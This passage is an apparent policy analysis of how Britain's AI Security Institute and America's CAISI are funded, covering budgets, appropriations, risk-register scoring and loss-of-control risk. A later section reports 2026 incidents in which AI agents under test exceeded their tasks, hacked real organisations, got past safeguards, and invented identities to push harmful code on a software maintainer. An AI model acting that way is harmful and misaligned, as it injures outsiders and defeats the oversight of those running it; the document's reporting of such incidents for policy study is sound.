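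The Green Book offers a partial answer, called a switching value. Officials work out how large an unknown number would have to be to change the decision, rather than estimating the number itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a serious AI-assisted attack on British hospitals would cost £3 billion. AISI's £60 million a year would then pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by two percentage points, say from 5% to 3%. If the attack would cost £30 billion, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. A minister who doesn't know the chance of an attack may still have a view on whether a testing institute could plausibly lower it by that much.

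This calculation sets too low a bar. AISI can find that a model is able to carry out an attack, but a company then has to strengthen its safeguards or a hospital has to repair its network to stop it. Even a good test has no benefit if nobody acts on the warning or if the company would have found the problem anyway.

The other reason is that a Budget decides how much to add to existing spending. If the extra money had been £40 million a year, it would have had to lower the chance of the £3 billion attack by another 1.3 percentage points to pay for itself. Evidence that the first £60 million was well spent does not show that the extra money would achieve this. An institute's first testers probably find the most obvious problems, so later money may buy less. It could also buy more if models improve too quickly for the existing staff to keep up. Applying the Green Book can make officials state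 which outcome they expect, but it cannot establish whether they are right.

### What the £120 million could buy

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the increase on 24 October 2026, four days before his Budget. HM Treasury listed four security measures.

| Measure | £m | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
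| AISI | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Defence by AI agents, including a £25m fund for British firms |

These add up to £415 million. The Budget itself added £40 million for a unit to deal with rogue AI agents and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The £24 million, the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield together make up the £154 million the government says it is spending on cyber defences.

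AISI accounts for 29% of the funding for the four measures. Most of the rest pays for protection, and some of that would be useful even if forecasts about AI turned out wrong, which makes it a robust purchase in the previous section's terms. For example, a hospital that repairs its network is safer from human hackers too. The government can use testing, by contrast, to find out which protections will be too weak for the next generation of models.

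In the October announcement the Treasury gave no period for AISI's £120 million, although it stated that HM Treasury's extra £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth, would cover three years. The period makes a large difference. Added to the planned £60 million, the new money would give AISI:

- £180 million in 2027/28 if it had to spend everything in that year
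- £120 million a year if it spread the money over two years
- £100 million a year if the money lasted until the plan ends in March 2030

Under the last of these, AISI would have two-thirds more to spend each year. If a specialist costs £150,000 a year in salary and overheads (an invented figure), £40 million would pay for about 270 of them. AISI reports having just over 100 technical staff and could hardly recruit hundreds of specialists in a single year, so a one-year budget of £180 million would go mostly on computing, contractors and grants. Short-term funding also makes it harder to offer permanent jobs, and AISI already pays less than the companies it competes with for staff.

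The next spending review may settle whether AISI's £60 million baseline rises or the Treasury treats the £120 million as a one-off. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), ministers say they will set out their longer-term vision in that review and in a separate ten-year plan.

### Ministers' reasons and the timing

Ministers mostly gave economic reasons for the security package. The Treasury argued that Britain would gain from AI only if its infrastructure and public services could withstand AI-enabled threats, and that the spending would give investors the confidence to build in the country. It wanted AISI to stay "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks". Professional Security also quotes the Budget as saying that risks increase as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. These reasons support spending more on AISI, but they don't explain why the increase was £120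 million rather than a smaller or larger amount.

The timing suggests that the Chancellor may also have wanted to look prepared. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the package alongside that scare and the security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models earlier in the year.

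The PHP scare almost certainly came too late to determine the sums, because the Treasury does not put together a package of this size in two days. The National Cyber Security Centre had already announced one part of it, the Cyber Shield, in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). techUK, the trade body for Britain's technology industry, had also asked for more AISI funding in its pre-Budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". The summer's incidents came early enough to influence the Treasury and may well have done so. But they were about hacking, and the largest sum went to biology, so the government was probably not reacting only to the headlines.

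Affordability does not explain much about AISI's budget either. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, raised its spring forecast of government debt interest by an average of £14 billion a year. AISI's £120 million is less than 1% of one year's increase. Sums this small can double an institute's budget without affecting the public finances, so the amount AISI gets depends heavily on whether senior ministers pay attention to it. In June 2025 AISI was a small part of a plan for growth, and by October 2026 it was near the top of a Budget announcement.

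### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new biosecurity laboratory credits that could be worth twice its public funding. The Treasury presented the credits as a vote of confidence in Britain. They may also create a conflict of interest, since the government tests both companies' models for dangerous biological abilities.

The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the laboratory does. If it only uses AI to spot outbreaks, the companies are ordinary suppliers giving a very large discount. If it also advises on whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, it will be judging firms that provide much of its equipment. The government had not publicly settled the laboratory's role when Eastern Eye reported on the plan. According to the report, the laboratory's work would include risks that could arise as AI systems become more powerful, which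 sounds closer to the advisory role.

The credits can affect the institute's work even if nobody behaves corruptly. Scientists who build their methods around two companies' models will find it hard to switch when the credits run out. A director negotiating for more credits may also prefer to raise a bad result privately. On the other hand, scientists have to use these models to study them, and the same access would have cost the public up to £200 million at full price. The companies value the credits at the price customers pay, so their own costs are probably well below that.

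AISI's reliance on the companies' goodwill for early access to models is more serious than its reliance on their credits, which adds a modest risk that is easier to manage. The government could publish the terms, bar the companies from withdrawing credits because of a finding, and leave all judgements about their models to AISI. It could also keep enough cash in the laboratory's budget to buy from a competitor.

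### Who checks whether the money is well spent

The National Audit Office examines whether departments get value for money and reports to Parliament. UK Research and Innovation and ARIA are separate public bodies with their own audited accounts, but AISI is part of DSIT, so its spending is included in the department's accounts. DSIT's research budget alone is £58.5 billion over four years. AISI's original plan was for £240 million, about 0.4% of that, so an auditor choosing what to examine by size would not start with AISI.

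A useful audit would cover how often AISI found a weakness that the developer had missed, whether the developer then fixed it, and whether any government department changed its plans as a result. Counting AISI's staff and the models it tests would not be enough. Some of this information is commercially sensitive or secret, but a parliamentary committee can take evidence in private.

In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models for testing before release. It wanted the next government to name any that had refused. Access directly affects value for money, because a team without access to the newest model costs the same and learns less. The £120 million announced in October 2026 did not come with any power for AISI to demand access to models.

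## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the congressional budget

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise that to $28 million and to cut the budget of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from $1,847.1 million to $854 million. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, before Congress had agreed to either change.

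The US president can only request a budget, and Congress often refuses the request, whereas Parliament normally approves a British Chancellor's Budget. For fiscal 2026, the administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by about 57%, but congressional negotiators settled on a cut of nearly 4%, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

### From a memo to a budget

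Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out the calendar that NIST follows. Its main steps are:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget, which both serve the president, send agencies a memo on research priorities.
- NIST drafts a request for the Department of Commerce, which fits it to its own priorities and sends it to the Office of Management and Budget.
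- The president sends the whole federal budget to Congress.
- The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill.
- The two chambers agree on one text, and the president signs it.

After that, the executive branch still has to review NIST's plan for spending the money.

The bill that funds CAISI also funds the FBI, NASA and the national census. The House version for 2027 totals $77.3 billion. The $28 million requested for CAISI is less than 0.04% of that, so few members of Congress will base their vote on it.

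The process is also slow. In June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. If its staff noticed a new danger that month and requested money to test for it, the money would arrive about sixteen months later at the earliest, whereas Zero Energy took AISI five months.

An agency can sometimes move money it already has, but Congress limits this too. MeriTalk reported that under the 2026 deal, agencies need congressional approval to move money into a new programme, or to cut an existing programme's staff or funding by more than 5%. DSIT, by contrast, kept the right to move money between its research programmes. Congress's rule protects small programmes from officials who want to cut them, but it also makes it harder for officials who support CAISI to expand it during the year.

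### A floor for AI research and a ceiling for CAISI

The appropriations act gives NIST a single sum for research, which was $1,249.2 million in fiscal 2026. Congress divides that sum in an explanatory statement, which the negotiators publish with the bill. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement's two instructions on AI. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI.

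Congress guaranteed a minimum budget for NIST's AI work as a whole but set only a maximum for CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models. NIST could have given CAISI $4 million and still followed the instruction. Congress also told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, a large task that falls to CAISI even though its budget isn't guaranteed.

An explanatory statement is not law, but agencies usually follow it because the same committees will write their next budget. Congress can make parts of a statement binding by referring to them in the act. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) does this for economic development grants in its draft bill for 2027, which requires officials to spend the money in the amounts listed in a table in the statement. Congress could do the same to guarantee CAISI's budget.

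NIST's own documents put CAISI's base funding at $11 million instead of $10 million, and they give two different totals for 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of the $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal gave the total as $28 million.

The gap between $27 million and $28 million seems to come from an inflation adjustment. NIST's AI programme, which includes CAISI, had $56 million in fiscal 2026. Officials added $0.9 million for rising costs and then requested another $16.1 million, for a total of $73 million. The increase is $16.1 million from the adjusted figure, or $17 million from the original. Gates and Szakal apparently used the larger increase and assigned all of it to CAISI.

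The gap between $10 million and $11 million is harder to explain. NIST put $1 million more into AI in 2026 than the minimum Congress had set, and it may have given that million to CAISI. Or officials may have added the whole AI programme's inflation allowance to CAISI's $10 million, which would bring the centre to $10.9 million and, with the requested increase, to exactly $27 million. That would be an odd way to count, since most of the programme's costs arise outside CAISI. Either way, the administration was asking for roughly two and a half times the current budget.

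### What the extra money would buy

Of the $16 million, NIST would spend about $11 million on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST lists cyber, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the overall state of AI progress as subjects, but does not say how much each would get. Most of the money would therefore fund general capacity, and CAISI could change its priorities during the year without asking Congress.

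NIST also breaks the increase down by type of spending.

| Use of the increase | $m |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from outside government | 2.1 |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.3 |

The salary money would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. No job title includes biology, although biological threats are on the list of subjects. CAISI could borrow biologists from elsewhere in NIST, but the same request would cut NIST's biotechnology programme by 35%.

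Apart from three support staff, the new employees would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service. That could attract people who would never make a career in government, but CAISI would have to keep teaching newcomers how its tests work. NIST expects hiring to take time, and has budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year instead of 34.

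The submission also includes a forecast of what Congress would get for its money, measured in published reports on frontier models.

| Fiscal year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reports without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In 2027 the extra $16 million would fund four more reports, at $4 million each. By 2029 it would fund seven more a year, at about $2.3 million each if the yearly sum stayed the same. A member of Congress can use these figures to compare the results with and without the increase. The British government did not offer such a comparison when it announced £120 million for AISI.

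However, counting reports is as weak a measure as counting the models AISI tests, and CAISI could meet the target by testing easy models or writing superficial reports. Some of its most useful findings may also be too sensitive to publish, and so would not count. The forecast levels off at twelve reports a year from 2029, so NIST is assuming that demand for published tests will stop growing when its new staff have settled in.

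The centre's stated purpose has changed more than the threats it studies. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in late 2024 it and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for cyber and biological abilities before their release. It still studies both, but NIST now justifies the spending mainly by citing "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and does not use the word "safety" in its case for the increase. The emphasis on Chinese models and the promise to protect free speech both fit that aim. The free speech promise could lead CAISI to spend part of its $5 million on testing how models answer political questions instead of whether they are dangerous.

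### Growth inside a shrinking agency

Of the proposed $993 million cut to NIST, $663 million is money for local projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget for one year. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall from $1,183.9 million to $854 million, a cut of 28%. More than half of the remaining cut comes from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small and medium-sized manufacturers.

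The administration's request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%, and AI is the only programme for which it seeks more money. Funding would fall by 32% for quantum research, 5% for cybersecurity and privacy, and a fifth for basic measurement research. The administration has chosen clearly between programmes, which the Pentagon's planners often failed to do. But CAISI needs advice from cybersecurity and biotechnology specialists to test whether a model can break into a network or help make a pathogen, and those specialists' programmes would have less money to provide it.

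Supporters of CAISI want Congress to avoid this trade-off. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, think tanks and the software company Workday, wrote to House appropriators in April asking for more money for both NIST and CAISI. They argued that NIST's expertise in measurement would help build public trust in AI and keep the United States competitive. They did not name a sum, so their letter is little help in deciding how much to provide.

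### Where the 2027 bill stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $1,299.8 million, about $446 million more than the administration requested. The laboratories would get $725.4 million, nearly $4 million less than the request. The committee restored the $175 million for manufacturers and added $274.6 million for local projects, which together account for the whole increase.

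These choices suggest why a testing centre struggles to compete for money in Congress. A member can point to a factory or university building at home that the budget supports, while the benefits of a model evaluation are spread across the country and mostly invisible.

The Senate Appropriations Committee published its own bill on 12 November. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026), which mentions AI among the fields in which senators want the United States to lead. Neither committee's summary gives a figure for CAISI. By 17 November, the Senate committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

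Until Congress agrees, a stopgap law keeps spending at the 2026 level. It expires on 11 December, when Congress must pass full budgets, extend the stopgap or let agencies without a budget shut down, as they did for 43 days in autumn 2025. Many Democrats prefer to wait until January, when they take control of both chambers, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026).

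A longer stopgap would probably hurt CAISI more than most agencies, because it would have to put off most of its 34 new posts, while a programme that expects a flat budget loses little from a freeze. The administration sent its request to Congress in the spring, before OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The requested increase therefore doesn't take that attack into account, and CAISI has not yet received the money.

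### Proposals to put the centre into law

No law requires CAISI to exist. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, would change that and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide money, so the appropriations committees would still have to approve the funding every year.

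| Proposal | $m a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's direction for fiscal 2026 | Up to 10 | In force, extended by the stopgap |
| Obernolte's bill | 20 | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 or 28 | Awaiting a decision by Congress |
| Obernolte's amendment | 100 | Withdrawn |

The bill authorises less than the administration asked for. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the work the bill assigns to the centre, and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the argument over money to endanger the bill. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

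At the July hearing, Obernolte repeated that the right amount was probably close to $100 million, and said the attack on Hugging Face made CAISI's work more urgent. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources but did not endorse a figure, according to FedScoop. The attack is a good reason to think $10 million is too little, but it doesn't show that $100 million is right, because nobody has published a list of the tests, staff and computers that the larger sum would buy.

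Some evidence also suggests that NIST would struggle to spend so much at once. In fiscal 2025 it had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million of it. At the request's ratio of posts to money, an increase from $10 million to $100 million would mean about 190 new posts, twice as many as NIST's entire AI programme had in 2026. A change of administration during fiscal 2025 may explain some of the uncommitted money, and CAISI could spend more on contractors and computing instead of staff. Still, increasing the budget over several years looks more practical than raising it tenfold in one.

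Obernolte's bill limits the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. He proposed removing that limit, then withdrew the proposal because the right number was unclear. That uncertainty seems a better reason to remove the limit than to keep it, because CAISI can leave posts empty if the limit is too high but has to wait for a new law if it is too low.

A permanent legal basis would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close the centre or change its job, but it could also keep the centre in the wrong agency. A draft dated 16 June from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a possible study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and how much funding it should get. NIST has long experience in measurement, but an independent agency could set its own priorities and would not have to share a budget with manufacturing advice and building repairs.

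On the day it approved the bill, the committee also approved five others that would give NIST new work, including tracking flaws in AI models and measuring how much energy and water data centres use. A month earlier, House appropriators had voted to give NIST's laboratories $118.5 million less than in 2026. Different committees assign the work and set the funding, and neither has to make the two match.

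Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, on a broader draft bill that would combine the centre's legal basis with rules for frontier models and a ban on many state AI laws. A small measure can pass Congress as part of a large package, but opponents of the ban would have a reason to vote against CAISI's legal basis too. If Obernolte's original bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

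### Comparing the American and British budgets

AISI had £66 million in 2025/26, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is more than eight times CAISI's budget, but the two sums do not cover the same work.

| Body | Year | Budget | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | The centre alone |
| NIST's AI programme | Fiscal 2026 | $56m | CAISI and NIST's other AI research and standards work |
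| AISI | 2025/26 | £66m | The whole institute, including research on making models safe |

In the United States, other parts of NIST or other agencies would do some of the research that AISI does itself. Comparing AISI with NIST's whole AI programme reduces the gap to about one and a half times, but that probably overstates comparable US spending, because much of NIST's AI work is unrelated to testing frontier models. The £66 million also excludes AISI's use of national computers, so it understates what Britain spends on testing.

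## Funding against threats that are poorly defined

The British government ranks public dangers in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, appeared on 14 July and covers 95 risks, from flooding to attacks with chemical weapons. Officials score each one for likelihood and impact, but they assess AI by a separate method without such scores. A department that wants money for AI therefore cannot directly compare the risk from AI with the risk of a flood.

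### How officials score a danger

Each risk's lead department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Expert panels challenge the scenario, and it is scored from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) lists the likelihood bands.

| Score | Chance of the scenario happening |
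|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The likelihood score is the chance of an event within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for cyber attacks and other malicious acts, because those threats can change much more quickly. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, economic cost and damage to essential services. Under an older internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, departments had to score details such as evacuations, food supplies and public outrage from 0 to 5.

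The bands are wide enough to hold estimates that differ slightly, but not ones that differ greatly. In the first section's invented example, one expert put the chance of an attack on the power grid at 0.01% a year and another put it at 2%. Over two years, those chances are about 0.02% and 4%, which fall in bands 1 and 3.

To include a risk under the older guide, officials also generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year, or credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry out the attack and that Britain was vulnerable to it. They put risks that fell short on a list for later review. One accepted reason was "There is not enough evidence to be able to assess it."

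This method can cover unknown dangers. The register includes "disease X", a future pandemic caused by a germ nobody has identified. Officials rate its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5% to 25%, and assume that up to half the population falls ill. They can make these estimates because pandemics have happened before, and because they can measure the harm in illness and death whatever the germ turns out to be.

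A well-defined scenario can also be the wrong one. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) acknowledges that before Covid-19, planners based their worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. They now plan for all five routes by which a disease can spread, so their plans depend less on guessing which disease will come next.

### AI as a chronic risk

The government calls AI a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem, like climate change, that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 describes 26 such risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science judged that the usual estimates of probability and impact worked less well for these risks, and used workshops about possible futures instead.

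Their assessment of AI covers disinformation, fraud, job losses, cyber attacks and the concentration of power in a few companies. It warns that people might use frontier AI to design biological weapons, and links this to the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, which the register does score. It does not mention loss of control over AI.

AI also affects the register indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks could make sudden emergencies worse. The guide's example is a cyber attack, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. This approach sensibly avoids counting the same attack under both AI and cyber. But it works only for dangers already on the list, and none of the new risks the guide describes for 2026 is an AI system acting outside its operators' control.

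In February, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was a chronic risk and that DSIT kept its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact for them.

AISI was already receiving £66 million a year without a scored entry for AI in the National Risk Register, which does not set budgets. But the Cabinet Office uses the classified assessment to plan for the most severe risks, and a department asking for money can cite a score that colleagues elsewhere in government have accepted. Loss of control has no such score, so DSIT has to use its own register to make the case for funding.

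### A danger that fits and one that does not

Officials already have scenarios for chemical and biological attacks, with estimates of deaths and disruption. If an AI model could help somebody carry out such an attack, they only need to estimate how much it raises the likelihood. Evaluators can study this by giving people harmless stand-in tasks and comparing those who have the model's help with those who don't. Converting the result into a change in the yearly chance of an attack is still hard, but everybody agrees on what to estimate.

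An AI system acting outside its operators' control is much harder to fit in. Officials would first have to classify it as either an accident, which is assessed over five years, or a malicious act, which is assessed over two. Under the older guide, whether an attack qualifies depends on the attacker's intent, and experts disagree about whether an AI system can have intent. Officials would then need a scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, with different paths from the first failure to the final harm. A country might notice a sudden loss within hours, but a gradual one only after years of handing decisions to AI systems.

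People can assign a probability even to a poorly defined threat. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article in the Australian security publication The Strategist, put the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10% to 20%. On the British scale that is band 4, the same as disease X. But losing control could mean anything from an agent ignoring its instructions for an afternoon to the end of human government. Without an agreed scenario, governments can't use the percentage to decide how much to spend.

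*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from each of 18 kinds of AI risk over five years if current trends continued. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. They are not independent, so the figure implied by the experts' answers is lower. The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which a finance ministry would value very differently.

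### What a vague threat does to a funding bid

A team asking the Treasury for money has to say what harm it would prevent, what it would build and when it would finish. For the two dangers above, its answers might look like this.

| | Help with a known weapon | AI outside its operators' control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to value | Deaths and costs from an attack that planners have already studied | Anything from a few hours of cleaning up to human extinction |
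| Test to build | A comparison of people with and without the model | Tests for several warning signs, such as deceiving testers or going beyond the task |
| Point at which the work is done | Every new model tested against an agreed limit | None agreed |

The Treasury's switching-value calculation is almost useless here because there is no value for the harm. If a loss of control would cost £100 million, AISI's planned £60 million a year would have to cut the yearly chance of one by 60 percentage points to pay for itself. If it would cost £1 trillion, a cut of 0.006 points would be enough. The case for funding would then depend on which figure was chosen, and AISI's performance would hardly matter.

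Without an agreed test, the team has to use substitutes, such as measuring whether a model hides its abilities or breaks rules under pressure. But a model might pass every such test and still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. With no end point, Treasury officials also can't tell slow progress from none. They may prefer the weapons bid because they can check whether the team delivered what it proposed, even if the other danger is greater.

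The government has tools for thinking about futures it cannot score. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, describes for policymakers five ways AI might develop. They range from slow progress to rapid progress with "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A department could check whether a proposed team would be useful in most of them, much as Davis tested aircraft against many wars. That would strengthen a bid, but it would not show how much the prevented harm is worth.

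In Britain, the job of defining vague AI threats more precisely falls largely to AISI. When an MP asked in March whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate, a minister pointed to the institute. The government therefore has to start funding work on loss of control before the threat is well defined, because that funding pays for the people who will define it.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

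In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported incidents of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a series of cases in which models being tested hacked organisations, including governments. According to The Straits Times, it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

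AISI found its own case during routine work, not in response to the companies' announcements. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. They ran the same kind of challenge 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access, and switched off the companies' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

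In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Most came from one sustained effort by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

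| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs influenced one another, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that an earlier agent had left. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. In others, the agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed.

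These events were milder than loss of control in the strict sense. The agents stayed inside the part of AISI's system meant to contain them and used the internet access AISI had given them. AISI could not tell how far the main agent understood that its targets were real. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the companies' incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI's case makes that less likely, because a public body saw related behaviour in its own tests and had to admit mistakes.

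The incidents gave officials a specific threat to plan for, an AI agent that goes beyond its task and acts against outsiders. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI, the NCSC and the department responsible for digital policy would develop ways to contain such agents. He also promised changes to a cyber security bill, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The Budget on 28 October then provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", as Professional Security reported. Ministers would have had difficulty defining the unit's job so briefly a year earlier.

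The new unit risks preparing only for a repeat of July. An agent that attacks a software project leaves traces that investigators can follow, but a gradual loss of control might produce no single incident to respond to. The pandemic planners faced a similar problem and prepared for every route of transmission. The unit could similarly list the ways an agent can affect the world, such as through the internet, stolen passwords or the people it talks to, and monitor all of them.

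### What AISI's response can prove

According to Cyber Daily, AISI stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert and published an account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Supporters of general capacity could take this as evidence that a team built for many purposes can cope with a surprise. AISI already had security staff watching its network, specialists who could interpret what the agents had done, and working relationships with both companies, and a government without such a team could not have built one in a week.

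The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents may have been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI said its general monitoring caught the problem only after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked it sooner. This is an argument for a specialised tool. AISI had also caused part of the problem by how it set up the test, and had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It deserves credit for responding quickly, but dealing with an accident in its own tests is easier than detecting one in another organisation's.

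The surprise was also fairly close to AISI's existing work. Cyber specialists were running a cyber test, and the agents misbehaved by attempting a cyber attack. In the invented example from the defence section, general capacity scored 60 against an unforeseen danger and specialised cyber tests scored 20, but this episode supports the cyber tests at least as much as it supports general capacity. A danger in which AISI had little experience, such as AI agents destabilising a financial market, would be a better test of general capacity.

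One success is enough to refute the claim that a general team is useless against anything it did not expect, but it can't show whether the right score is 60 or 35, because nobody knows how a different team would have done or how many similar events AISI missed. AISI is now checking its past tests for unnoticed cases. If it finds several, its response in July will look more like luck than it does now. The interruption to its work also matters, because a single incident took up much of the capacity that was supposed to be available for anything for about two months. Most evaluations resumed only around 1 October.

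### Paying before the threat is clear

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build the ability to regulate advanced AI now and decide later how much to use it. Their main reason is that officials who wait to start until the danger is obvious may finish too late. The essay covers regulation broadly, including the capacity to test models before release. Building this ability early has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

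In a hypothetical case, a testing team costs £20 million a year, and officials see a 10% chance that a new danger will become clear in three years. If they start building the team now, they will spend £60 million before they find out whether the danger has arrived. Waiting until then would save that money, but because the team takes two years to build, they would have no working team for the first two years of the danger if it does arrive.

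Starting now pays for itself if a working team would prevent at least £300 million of harm in each of those two years, because that totals £600 million, and 10% of £600 million is £60 million. If the team took only six months to build, it would need to prevent harm at a rate of £1.2 billion a year to break even.

Winter and Bullock list long lead times as an assumption, so evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. AISI's existing staff built Zero Energy in five months. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found that American agencies routinely take three to six months to hire people, even under their faster procedures. The highest security clearances can take six months to more than a year. These delays partly overlap, so a year or two seems a reasonable guess for setting up a new team with secure facilities. That is long enough to support the argument when models change every few months,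 though a government with an existing team can expand it faster.

The best argument against building testing capacity early is that a government cannot store it as it stores vaccines. Tests stop being informative once most models score near the maximum, staff leave for better-paid jobs, and companies or other governments can withdraw access to models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models. Narayan confirmed in October that AISI was testing them again. A British team built three years early might therefore have been unable to test the newest models during the block, even if it was fully staffed.

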